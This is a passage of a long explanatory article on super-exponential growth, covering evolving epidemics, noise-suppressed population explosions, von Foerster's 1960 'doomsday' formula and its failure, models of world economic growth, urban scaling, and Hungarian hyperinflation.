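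A tumour's growth can accelerate for longer than this if the help depends on the tumour's total size but the crowding is only local. The tumour can then spread into new tissue, where there is still room, and its growth rate keeps rising until the cells have all the oxygen they can use.

### Epidemics that evolve

An epidemic normally starts exponentially, because each infected person infects others at a steady rate while almost everyone can still catch the disease. *Interplay between evolutionary and epidemic time scales* (Lamata-Otín, Arenas and colleagues, 2026) models an epidemic in which the pathogen also evolves. Each infected person meets k people a day and infects each susceptible one with probability λ. Mutations are as likely to lower λ as to raise it, but strains with a higher λ cause more new infections, so the average λ rises. While almost everyone is susceptible, it rises at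 a speed of k times the variance of λ. Similarly, the mixed tumour's growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of its cells' growth rates.

Mutation spreads the strains out steadily, so the variance grows in proportion to time and the increase in the average λ in proportion to time squared. The infected share of the population is then

i(t) = i₀ exp[μ(R₀ − 1)t + k²Dt³/6]

where i₀ is the share infected at the start, μ is the recovery rate, R₀ is the number of people each case infects at first, and D measures the speed of mutation. In one of the settings they simulated, R₀ is 2, infections last a week on average, k is 10 and D is one millionth. The growth rate rises from 14% a day to 19% after 30 days, if enough people are still susceptible.

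The t³ makes this growth super-exponential, but the number of cases would stay finite at every date even with an unlimited supply of people to infect, because the growth rate rises with time and not with the number of cases. The growth rate also has an upper limit, since λ is a probability and can't exceed one. In the model, the epidemic runs out of susceptible people long before λ reaches one.

Because of this dependence on time, a temporary measure that holds down cases gives the pathogen time to evolve while most people are still susceptible. If the measure ends too soon, the later peak can be higher than with no measure at all. The model has no direct confirmation in epidemic data. Lamata-Otín and colleagues cite a report of super-exponential growth in influenza outbreaks, but its authors attributed the growth to how people adapt their behaviour.

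### Whole numbers and minimum times

The equations so far treat numbers as continuous, whereas molecules, cells and animals come in whole numbers and reproduce at random moments. That alone does not prevent an infinity. Suppose that n individuals together produce births at an average rate of n² per unit of time. The average wait for the next birth is 1/n², so the expected time for infinitely many births, starting from one individual, is

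1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.64

A waiting time with a finite average is finite with probability one, so the population is certain to pass every whole number by some finite but random time. Once it reaches 1,000, the infinitely many remaining births together take about 0.001 units of time on average. If the birth rate is n instead of n², the expected waits add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is infinite, and the population never becomes infinite. The requirement that the expected waits have a finite sum is the blow-up condition with a sum in place of the integral.

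The n² process is impossible because each individual's birth rate would have to rise in proportion to the population. In a population of a million, each individual would have to give birth a million times per unit of time. Suppose instead that newborns must wait at least a time τ before reproducing, that parents must wait at least τ between births, and that young are born singly. In any period of length τ, each individual alive at the start then gives birth at most once, and the newborns not at all. The population can therefore at most double in that period, however much its members help one another. Larger litters allow faster growth, but it is still at most exponential as long as litter size has a limit.

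The same argument applies to people and, in a more general form, to machines that build better machines. The limit can be very high. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes could have about 5 × 10²¹ descendants after a day if nothing stopped it.

### Random noise

Mao, Marion and Renshaw (2002), in *Environmental Brownian Noise Suppresses Explosions in Population Dynamics*, found what looks like a much more general protection. They consider a population whose members help one another, so that

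dx/dt = x(b + ax)

with a and b positive. If both are 1 and x starts at 0.5, the population becomes infinite at t = 1.10. In another of their examples, two species would each level off if alone, but each helps the other more than it crowds itself. Both start at 1 and become infinite at t = 0.69.

They then added white noise, which fluctuates infinitely fast and has no memory, to a to represent environmental disturbance. With probability one, the population no longer reaches infinity in finite time, however weak the noise. *On a generalized population dynamics equation with environmental noise* (Tian, Wei and Wu, 2020) proves a similar result for a wider class of equations.

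The reason is that equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. A population that rises by 50% and then falls by 50% ends at 75% of its original size. Here the percentage swings are proportional to x, so the losses they cause grow with x². If ε is the strength of the noise, the logarithm of the population changes at an average speed of

b + ax − ε²x²/2

For large x, the last term outweighs the others and makes the population shrink. With a and b at 1 and ε at 0.25, this happens above a size of about 33. With ε at 0.001, it happens only above two million, so the population can still surge enormously when the noise is weak.

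This protection depends on where the noise acts. If it disturbs only b, the percentage swings do not grow with the population, and x can still reach infinity. It also depends on the noise having no memory. Real weather lasts for hours or seasons, so suppose that a varies smoothly and at random around a positive average. The reciprocal of the population, y = 1/x, then follows

dy/dt = −by − a(t)

and sooner or later falls to zero, at which point x is infinite. A bad spell can delay this, but near the end the population grows so fast that the weather has no time to change.

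## World population and the infinity date of November 2026

World population is the best-known real example of hyperbolic growth. In 1960 von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. On that day the population was about 8.3 billion and growing by a little over 0.8% a year.

### The coalition argument and the formula

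Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. He and his co-authors put their argument about coalitions in terms of game theory. If the coalitions grow strong enough, the whole population acts like a single player with nature as its only opponent. A larger coalition should play better, so the growth rate a should rise with the population N:

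a = a₀N^(1/k)

The solution is N = K/(D − t)^k, where D is the date of the infinity. Von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. They left the 1958 figure out of the calculation and chose the three constants that best fitted the rest:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%. The tentative assumption had been that the growth rate depended only weakly on population, but with k at 0.99 it is almost exactly proportional to population, so the speed of growth is proportional to the square of population. Each doubling then takes about half of the time left before D, which in 1960 was 33 years. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the doubling time should have fallen to about five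 years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

The formula works less well for the distant past. It gives 95 million people for the year AD 1, whereas modern estimates start at about 170 million, so growth over the following centuries was slower than the formula implies. Von Foerster and colleagues jokingly used it to date "Adam", the moment when the population was one, to about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

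### How far the date was a joke

The formula gives the date only as 2026.87. A hundredth of a year is nearly four days, so this could mean any day from 12 to 16 November. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday. Interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the choice of the 13th a joke and points to the stated error of plus or minus five and a half years.

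Many readers missed the joke. Two weeks after the paper appeared, Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960). Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, did little to correct them and defended the paper with a straight face in replies to critics. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian Alan MacEachern (2026) reports finding a draft among von Foerster's papers in which humanity would "choke" to death on the day. The published version says that our great-great-grandchildren will be "squeezed to death". Von Foerster also wrote a withering reply to a letter about the paper that *Science* had sent him, then had to revise it in a hurry when he learned that the letter was a joke too.

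The mathematics was serious, however, and so was the claim that the curve described real growth. That claim is wrong even allowing for the margin of error of five and a half years in D. If D were that much later and the other constants stayed the same, the formula would give 33 billion people for November 2026, four times the true number.

### The formula against the record

The table compares the formula with the United Nations' mid-year population estimates. The growth rates are yearly averages between consecutive rows.

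| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate, formula | Growth rate, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 30% | 0.9% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | | |

For three decades the formula's estimates were slightly too low. They matched the true population in about 1993, the year MacEachern told Gibbs the formula began to lose accuracy. Three years later the estimates were several percent too high, and by 2025 they were 16 times the true figure.

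The growth rates show that the law failed earlier. Population growth peaked in the 1960s at a little over 2% a year, well above the formula's 1.6%, and then began to fall while the formula's rate kept rising. The two rates were equal in the 1970s, and by the 1980s the actual rate was clearly lower. But the fast growth of the 1960s had left the population about 10% above the curve, and the curve didn't catch up until 1993. Anyone who checked only the population would have thought the formula still worked for about 25 years after its central assumption, that the growth rate rises with population, had stopped being true.

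Even if fertility had not fallen, the population could not have followed the formula until 2026. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so if every one of them had a baby every year and nobody died, the population would grow by about 25% a year. The formula passes that rate at the end of 2022. The same kind of limit applies to other animals that must wait between births. Standing room would have become a limit much later, because the formula reaches one person per square metre of land only about 11 hours before the infinity.

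### Why more people could mean faster growth

The economist Michael Kremer proposed a mechanism for how a larger coalition gets better at surviving, which von Foerster and colleagues had not explained. His model, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), combines two old ideas. The first is that more people have more ideas, which everyone can then use. The second, which the English economist Thomas Malthus argued in 1798, is that population grows until it reaches the limit of the food supply.

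Suppose that the amount of land is fixed and that N people with technology A produce

Y = AN^α

where α is between zero and one. Because they share the same land, doubling the number of people less than doubles output. Output per person is AN^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. In a Malthusian world, people multiply whenever output per person is above the level y₀ at which births just balance deaths, and die off whenever it is below. The population therefore settles where

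N^(1−α) = A/y₀

and any improvement in technology turns into more people. If α is 2/3, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people at the same standard of living.

Now suppose that each person has the same small chance of an invention, and that each invention improves technology by the same percentage. Technology then has a growth rate of gN, where g is a constant. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

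dN/dt = gN²/(1 − α)

This is the hyperbolic law with a power of two, almost exactly what von Foerster and colleagues found by fitting a curve.

The result still holds if ideas get harder to find, as long as the effect isn't too strong. Suppose better technology makes further progress more difficult, so that the growth rate of A is gN/A^β. Since A is proportional to N^(1−α), the growth rate of population is then proportional to N^(1−β(1−α)). This still rises with population as long as β is less than 1/(1 − α), which is three when α is 2/3. The limit is this high because, under Malthusian population growth, a small advance in technology leads to many more inventors.

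### Kremer's tests

Kremer compared population with its growth rate from one million BC to 1990. Until the last few decades of that period, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population, by about half a percentage point for each extra billion people. The 1960 formula implies nearly the same increase per billion.

That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both calculations use some of the same guesses about the size of ancient populations. The fit also depends heavily on the last few centuries, when population and its growth rate rose together, along with trade, literacy, science and much else. And inventions clustered in places such as ancient Greece, Song China and England during the Industrial Revolution, rather than appearing evenly wherever there were people.

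His other test avoids some of these problems. When the last ice age ended, the rising sea cut the human population into groups that had almost no contact for about ten thousand years. They lived in the Old World (Africa, Europe and Asia), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. All of them started as hunter-gatherers with similar tools, so the regions with the most land should have begun with the most people. If population drives invention, those regions should then have progressed fastest and ended up with the most people per square kilometre.

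By about 1500, just as contact was resuming, the Old World had roughly 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4, Australia 0.03 and Tasmania 0.02. The people of Flinders Island had died out. The regions' levels of technology ranked in the same order. The Old World had iron and gunpowder, and the Americas had farming and cities. Australians and Tasmanians lived by hunting and gathering, but Tasmanians lacked the spear-throwers and boomerangs of the mainland.

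The order is striking, but there are only five cases, and they differed in more than size. The Old World had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, and much of Australia is desert. The population figures for Australia and Tasmania are also so uncertain that their order might be reversed. The test does show that the link between population and progress was not just a coincidence of both rising over world history. It is much weaker evidence about the exact power in the growth law, which determines whether the curve reaches infinity.

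### Why population stopped following resources

The Malthusian half of Kremer's loop broke. While it held, better technology fed more people and left the standard of living roughly where it was. In general, output per person grows at the rate

(growth rate of A) − (1 − α) × (growth rate of N)

so if population grows more slowly than technology allows, people get richer. As technology sped up, population could not keep pace, and incomes began to rise. At first this made populations grow faster, because fewer children died. Then people began to have fewer children. Kremer built this into a fuller version of his model, in which population growth rises with income when people are poor and falls once they are better off.

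Demographers call the change from high to low death and birth rates the demographic transition. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to have the family they want. Schooling makes each child more expensive, and women with more education and better-paid work give up more income when they have another. Contraception makes it easier to limit births. Researchers still argue over how much each factor matters, but fertility has fallen in nearly every country that has become richer and better educated. The world average was about five children per woman in the early 1960s and is now a little over two.

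This contradicted an assumption in the 1960 paper. Von Foerster and colleagues treated the growth rate as a reflection of the standard of living, so a more successful coalition would both live better and grow faster. That was true up to a point, after which living better made the coalition grow more slowly.

A more recent model describes the turn without explaining it. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, use the equation

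dy/dt = (y/τ)e^(Ky)

where y is the population as a multiple of its size at the start of the period and τ is a constant time. If K is positive, the growth rate rises with population and the equation reaches infinity in finite time. If Ky is small and positive, the equation is approximately the one behind the doomsday formula. If K is negative, the growth rate falls as the population grows. They find that K changed from 0.072 to −0.032 in about 1970, possibly because of better education, and warn that a return to positive values would bring the singularity back.

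Nothing in the equation makes K change, so it could not have predicted the turn. Its forecasts for the current period already look too high. The curve fitted to the years since 1970 reaches 73.9 billion people in 2260, a number Zaccone and Trachenko themselves call unsustainable. Reaching it would require average growth of 1% a year for 290 years, and growth has already dropped below that.

The United Nations expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then shrink, as Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026) reports. It may peak sooner. According to an analysis covered in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026), fertility is now probably below the level at which each generation replaces itself, for the first time in human history. The population is still growing because past growth left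 many young adults, who are having children now.

A thermal explosion stops when the fuel is gone, but world population growth slowed while food per person was still rising. The slowdown therefore came from a change in behaviour, half a century before the infinity date. Technology could keep accelerating after that, but through higher incomes and more researchers instead of more births.

### A failed forecast or a warning

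Most articles marking the anniversary treated the paper as a failed forecast. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) calls the estimate "dead wrong". Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not accounted for people choosing to have fewer children.

Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that von Foerster never expected a singularity. In Rocha's account, von Foerster wanted to show that past growth is useless for predicting a system that can adapt, and that humanity should limit its own numbers before a shortage of resources did.

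Much of the text supports Rocha. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and its last section calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. According to the paper, this would require the birth rate to fall by about half, to a little over two children per family. Shendruk notes that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, which is close to the fall the paper described.

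But reading the paper as a warning doesn't justify all of its claims. It also says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", and it offers the good fit as evidence that population really does grow this way. That hypothesis was testable, and it failed within about two decades. The paper was right that some control had to appear, but this follows without the curve, since an infinite number of people is impossible. The curve added a latest possible date for the change, which turned out to be far too late to be useful.

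"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also misjudged how population growth would be controlled. It described control as extraordinarily difficult to set up, and mentioned laws and heavy taxes on families with more than two children. Some governments did use force, most famously China with its one-child policy. But Brazil's fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to below two without such a policy.

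One of von Foerster's correspondents came closer. MacEachern found a November 1960 letter from a woman in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who had read about the paper in *Time*. She had two teenage daughters and a part-time job, and was pregnant again in middle age against her wishes. She wrote that if women could have only the children they wanted, "our problem of over population would soon be regulated". Von Foerster replied that he agreed with everything she said.

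## The world economy and cities

World population stopped growing hyperbolically by the 1970s. World output might have followed a hyperbola for longer, because it also includes the rising incomes of people who were having fewer children. In 10,000 BC about four million people lived near subsistence and produced perhaps $1.6 billion worth of goods and services a year, in 1990 dollars. By 2019 annual output had reached $73.6 trillion. It had doubled about 15 and a half times, with the earliest doublings taking millennia and the last taking 19 years.

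Output has therefore accelerated over the period as a whole. It is much harder to tell whether it accelerated smoothly, along a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, or passed through a few separate eras of exponential growth.

### A hyperbola with random shocks

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a random-growth model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In simplified form, it is

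growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is gross world product and s, B and δ are constants. The constant δ allows for decay, such as machines wearing out. Apart from the shocks, output grows exponentially if B is zero and hyperbolically if B is positive. For the years since 10,000 BC, Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46%, and the next doubling takes about a third less time.

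The shocks represent events such as plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and their effects carry forward into later growth. In Roodman's model, the losses from random swings rise with Y^B, exactly as fast as the growth does, so the shocks prevent an infinity only if they are strong enough. Roodman hoped they would make the infinity avoidable, as white noise does in the population equations of Mao and colleagues, but in the fitted model they are far too weak. Starting from the output of 2019, the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10⁶⁹, and the median date for reaching it is 2047. Other choices of data give medians from 2041 to 2060.

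The date of 2047 requires much faster growth than the world has had. On a hyperbola without shocks or decay, the time left until output becomes infinite is 1/(Bg), where g is the current growth rate. For that time to be 28 years in 2019, output would have to have been growing at 6.5% a year, but it grew at about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. The curve passes close to the actual level of output but rises nearly twice as fast, as the doomsday formula for population did in about 1993.

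With a growth rate of 3.7%, the formula gives 50 years. If growth stays at that rate, the predicted infinity stays 50 years away. The predicted date has already moved later in Roodman's results. Using data through 2000, his model put the median date at 2031, 31 years ahead. Adding data through 2019 moved it to 2047, still 28 years ahead.

In a companion article, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), Roodman tested how well the model would have predicted each observation from the earlier ones alone. When fitted to the data up to 1700, the model gave only a 5% chance that output in 1820 would be as high as it was. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile of the predictions, while all four figures since 1990 were low relative to the predictions. If the model were right, the percentiles would be spread evenly and in no particular order, but it underestimates growth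 in the Industrial Revolution and overestimates recent growth. The model looks much better when fitted to the whole record at once, because actual output then stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles.

Roodman does not expect output to become infinite. His equation treats investment as taking effect instantly, which may be accurate enough when the economy grows by 1% a year but not when it grows by 1% an hour. It also ignores natural resources. He simulated a related model in which production uses up resources that renew slowly. Output took off about 1,000 years sooner than in a version with fixed resources, but then the resources ran out and output fell to zero.

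### Separate exponential eras

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, explains the acceleration without hyperbolic growth. In his account, a new way of producing things starts as a tiny part of the economy but grows faster than the rest. Total growth speeds up once the new part is large enough to affect it, and settles at the new part's rate when the old part has become negligible. A tumour's growth accelerates for the same reason when it has two types of cell that grow at different rates.

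Hanson fitted two versions to estimates of world output over the past two million years. One adds four exponentials. The other, which he prefers, combines three exponentials with a formula that allows a transition to be sudden or gradual. The table gives the doubling time of each growth mode and the date when it became the largest.

| Growth mode | Four modes added | Three modes combined |
|---|---|---|
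| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years, from 4700 BC | 909 years, from 4856 BC |
| No clear interpretation | 58 years, from 1730 | |
| Industry | 15 years, from 1903 | 6.3 years, from 2020 |

The average errors of Hanson's two versions were 1.8% and 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. His versions had an advantage in this comparison, because each has eight adjustable constants and a hyperbola has three. His test on data up to 1900 is more convincing. From those data, the four-mode version predicted that output would multiply by 35 during the twentieth century, and the three-mode version predicted a factor of 22. Output actually multiplied by 37.

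The three-mode version also overestimates recent growth. When two modes are equally large, its formula gives the average of their growth rates. It has industry doubling every 6.3 years and matching farming in size in 2020, which implies that output was growing at about 5.5% a year by then.

A sum of finitely many exponentials never reaches infinity in finite time, because in the long run it grows at the rate of the fastest one. But Hanson considers whether another growth mode might be coming. In the three-mode version, the economy doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. A similar jump from industry would cut the doubling time to one or two weeks. This forecast relies on very few past transitions, though Hanson also includes the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode.

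Roodman points out that if such jumps kept happening, they would lead to a singularity after all. A mode that doubled every two weeks would complete nine doublings in 18 weeks, and one 150 times as fast would complete them in less than a day. Infinitely many such modes would fit into a finite time. Evidence for separate eras therefore doesn't rule out a singularity unless there is also a reason for the eras to stop, such as a limit on how fast anyone can build things. Hanson thought it quite unreasonable to expect an infinite series of modes.

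### Guesses about ancient growth

Both models rely on estimates of ancient output rather than measurements. Roodman calculated output in 10,000 BC by multiplying an estimate of the population by a subsistence income of $400 a year. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, reports that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He concludes that growth certainly sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this continued an older trend; a one-off change fits at least as well.

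In the discussion below his post, Garfinkel describes fitting the growth rate of population to a power of its size, using data up to 1700. The fitted power was between about −0.2 and 0.5. A power of zero would mean exponential growth, so the data could not rule out exponential growth. He also notes that maize and potatoes from the Americas probably raised population after 1500. Their arrival was a single event, and there is no reason to expect a similar one each time the population doubles.

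The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that growth must have accelerated before the Industrial Revolution. If population grew fivefold from AD 1 to 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000, while the usual estimates imply a factor of about 40. But Christiano agreed that the figure for AD 1 is very uncertain. If population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, and the evidence for an early acceleration is much weaker. He still preferred a smooth acceleration, because it needs fewer constants than three exponentials and fits the years since 1500 better. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials.

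Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals one, as in Kremer's model, even though any B above zero leads to a singularity. The objection is correct, but the ancient data remain inconclusive. Garfinkel's range for B includes zero and ends just below Roodman's estimate of 0.55 for output, so it is compatible with both exponential growth and a singularity.

Roodman had also tested the effect of data errors. When he cut the oldest output figures by almost two-thirds, and later ones by less, B fell to 0.49 and the median date moved to 2050. Raising them by the corresponding factors gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043. His result is therefore not sensitive to errors that all go in the same direction. Errors that vary from one century to the next are a bigger problem, because they can create an acceleration or hide one.

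Some evidence on productivity favours separate eras of growth. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that its growth tends to be additive, meaning that productivity rises by equal amounts each year rather than equal percentages. He also found that the yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Within each era, productivity would then grow more slowly than exponentially. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, also found additive growth across countries and periods.

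Roodman accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes, and that these may all be in the past. The reasonably reliable part of the record contains one large acceleration, followed by decades in which growth did not speed up. We can't tell from a single acceleration whether it followed a law.

### Why the richest economies grow steadily

Output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at about 2% a year since 1900, with no sign of speeding up, according to a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In the United States it has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820.

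This steadiness is surprising in theory. Roodman shows that if output feeds back into everything that produces it, including technology, population and capital, growth almost always speeds up or dies away rather than staying constant. But both links in Kremer's loop, from output to people and from people to ideas, have weakened.

American output has risen enormously since the 1820s, but population growth has fallen from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Meanwhile, each researcher contributes less to growth. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the growth rate of total factor productivity into two factors:

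growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of researchers can be measured by dividing spending on research and similar work by the wages of highly educated workers. By this measure, it has risen 23-fold in the United States since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. The growth rate is the product of the two, and has therefore fallen by a little less than half.

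The pattern is similar in particular industries. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity for crop yields has fallen by about 5% a year. Research productivity has also declined in more than 85% of the firms sampled.

The OECD describes a dispute over whether this is the right way to measure research productivity. Bloom and colleagues count percentage gains. Measured that way, a constant number of researchers will seem to become less productive if productivity rises by equal amounts each year, as Philippon found. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Percentage gains are the right measure for predicting whether growth will accelerate.

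Harder ideas alone might not have stopped the acceleration. A simplified version of Roodman's model with several inputs has the form

Y = A K^0.3 H^0.3 N^0.3

where A is technology, K is capital, H is skills and N is population. Suppose first that capital, skills and population all grow in proportion to output. Then Y is proportional to AY^0.9, and therefore to A^10. If a fixed share of output goes to research, and each dollar of research adds an amount proportional to A^φ to technology, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^φ × Y/A, or A^(9+φ). It keeps rising as long as φ is above −9.

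Roodman adapts the method of Bloom and colleagues and estimates φ at about −3 for the United States. A dollar of research then adds one-eighth as much each time technology doubles, but growth still accelerates if population responds to output. If population stays fixed, Y is proportional to AY^0.6, and therefore to A^2.5. Growth then accelerates only if φ is above −1.5, so it slows down at −3. At the strengths assumed here, growth in this model stops accelerating only if ideas get harder to find and population also stops responding to output.

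Growth has not slowed much because countries have put a rising share of their resources into research. Roodman quotes an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that each 1% improvement in technology raises the research effort needed for the next 1% by about 3.1%. At that rate, research effort growing at 4.3% a year sustains productivity growth of about 1.4% a year. If research effort grew only as fast as the American population did in the 2010s, productivity growth would eventually fall to about 0.2% a year. Machines that could do research might restore the lost feedback, because more output can buy more machines even if it doesn't lead to more births.

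### Cities and their singularity

Cities have economic feedback of their own. Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities*, compared cities of different sizes in the United States, Europe and China. They found that many quantities follow a power law,

Y = Y₀N^β

where N is a city's population and β is the scaling exponent. For total wages in American cities β was 1.12, and for new patents 1.27. For the total output of Chinese cities it was 1.15, which means that a city twice as large produces about 11% more per person. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute this to ideas spreading between people. Serious crime and new AIDS cases also rose faster than population. Housing and jobs rose in proportion to it, while road surface and the number of petrol stations rose more slowly.

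They then turned the comparison into an equation for growth. Suppose that keeping one resident for a year takes resources R, and adding a new one takes E. If a city spends everything it produces on these two purposes, its population grows at the speed

dN/dt = (Y₀/E)N^β − (R/E)N

If β is below one, the city levels off at a fixed size, as an animal does. If β is one, it grows exponentially. If β is above one and the city produces more than it needs for upkeep, its population becomes infinite in finite time. For example, if β is 1.15, and the first term starts at 4% of the population a year and the second at 2%, the city initially grows at 2% a year. It reaches 18 times its original size after 100 years and 100,000 times after 200, and becomes infinite after 231.

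Bettencourt and colleagues expect resources to run out first, after which the city stagnates or collapses. A major innovation can prevent this by starting a new cycle of growth, but a larger city has less time to find one. If upkeep is small and the constants stay the same, the time left before the infinity is proportional to N^(1−β), so a city ten times as large has 29% less time when β is 1.15. Bettencourt and colleagues conclude that major innovations must come faster and faster.

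Even with repeated innovation, each growth cycle has to be shorter than the last. If each cycle multiplied the population by ten, infinitely many cycles would fit into about 3.4 times the length of the first, so the city would need infinitely many innovations by a finite date. Inventing and adopting something like the railway takes years, so the cycles must eventually stop getting shorter, and growth can't stay on its curve.

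The equation also assumes that surplus output leads to more residents. In rich countries, it mostly raises incomes instead. A city can still attract people from elsewhere, but the number who could move there is finite.

### Whether one city follows the law

The exponents come from comparing different cities at one time, and they can be very different from the exponent for a single city growing over many years, which is what the growth equation describes. Suppose a city of ten million is 41% richer per person than a city of one million because it has a better harbour. Comparing them gives an exponent of 1.15, even if neither city would become richer per person by growing.

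Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, tested this with wages and population in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. Across cities, the exponent relating wages to population was 1.13 in 2006 and changed little over the years. When they followed individual cities over time, the exponent averaged between 4 and 5 but varied widely between cities.

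Such high exponents don't mean that the singularity is closer, because they can reflect wage growth unrelated to the size of cities. If a city's population grows by 1% a year and its total wages by 5%, its exponent is about 5, even if wages are rising at the same rate throughout the country. The exponent for an individual city therefore can't be used directly in the growth equation either.

Land use shows the opposite mismatch. Most of the 19 cities that Marquis and Barthelemy examined expanded roughly in proportion to their population, at least for long periods. Comparing the cities with one another suggests instead that cities become denser as they grow, because built-up area rose with population to a power of only 0.5 to 0.7. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) also reports a mismatch for built-up area, in 275 Chinese cities.

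The best evidence that size itself raises wages comes from Sweden. In *Scaling trajectories of cities*, Keuschnigg (2019) used data on individual workers to allow for differences between cities in industry, population and migration. When a city's population doubled over time, its average wage rose by 9.4%, whereas a city twice the size of another had an average wage only 3.9% higher. The 9.4% rise corresponds to an exponent of about 1.13. The effect was not robust in labour markets with fewer than 75,000 people.

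Even where output per person rises with city size, most residents may gain less than the average suggests. *Urban scaling laws arise from within-city inequalities* uses data from Sweden, Russia and the United States, and attributes 36–80% of the faster-than-proportional increase to extreme cases at the top, such as exceptionally productive people, which are more common in large cities.

The exponent also depends on where researchers draw a city's boundary, as Marquis and Barthelemy note. Suppose every worker produces the same amount everywhere, but a fifth of the workers in a city of ten million commute from outside its boundary. If nobody commutes into a city of 100,000, output per resident is 25% higher in the large city, and the comparison gives an exponent of 1.05 even though size brings no benefit. Bettencourt and colleagues tried to avoid this by including surrounding areas from which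 many people commute. But their definitions for American and European cities differed from those for Chinese cities, and the exponent for European output could lie between 1.09 and 1.46.

Because the exponents are so close to one, small errors in them matter. In the example of the city that becomes infinite after 231 years, lowering β from 1.15 to 1.05 means that this happens after 693 years instead. If β is exactly one, the city grows at 2% a year indefinitely.

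## Hyperinflation and asset bubbles

Hyperinflation is the most familiar case of super-exponential growth, because shoppers see it in prices. In August 1945 prices in Hungary were doubling about every seven weeks, and by the following June they were doubling every two days. Share prices can also accelerate during a bubble, but far less, and it is harder to show that they follow any law.

### Hungary and Zimbabwe

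Danyi (2022), in *Az 1945–1946-os hiperinfláció mértékének kritikai újraszámítása* (a critical recalculation of the hyperinflation), reconstructed the Hungarian inflation record day by day from archives. Each monthly figure in the table is the average, across the days of that month, of the price rise over the previous 30 days. The doubling times are calculated from these figures.

| Month | Monthly inflation | Doubling time |
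|---|---|---|
| August 1945 | 52% | 50 days |
| September | 74% | 38 days |
| October | 250% | 17 days |
| November | 364% | 14 days |
| December | 295% | 15 days |
| January 1946 | 73% | 38 days |
| February | 220% | 18 days |
| March | 496% | 12 days |
| April | 858% | 9 days |
| May | 8,873% | 4.6 days |
| June | 2.4 million % | 2.1 days |
| July | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ % | 15 hours |

The acceleration was not smooth. It paused in January, after the government had taken a 75% levy on banknotes in December.

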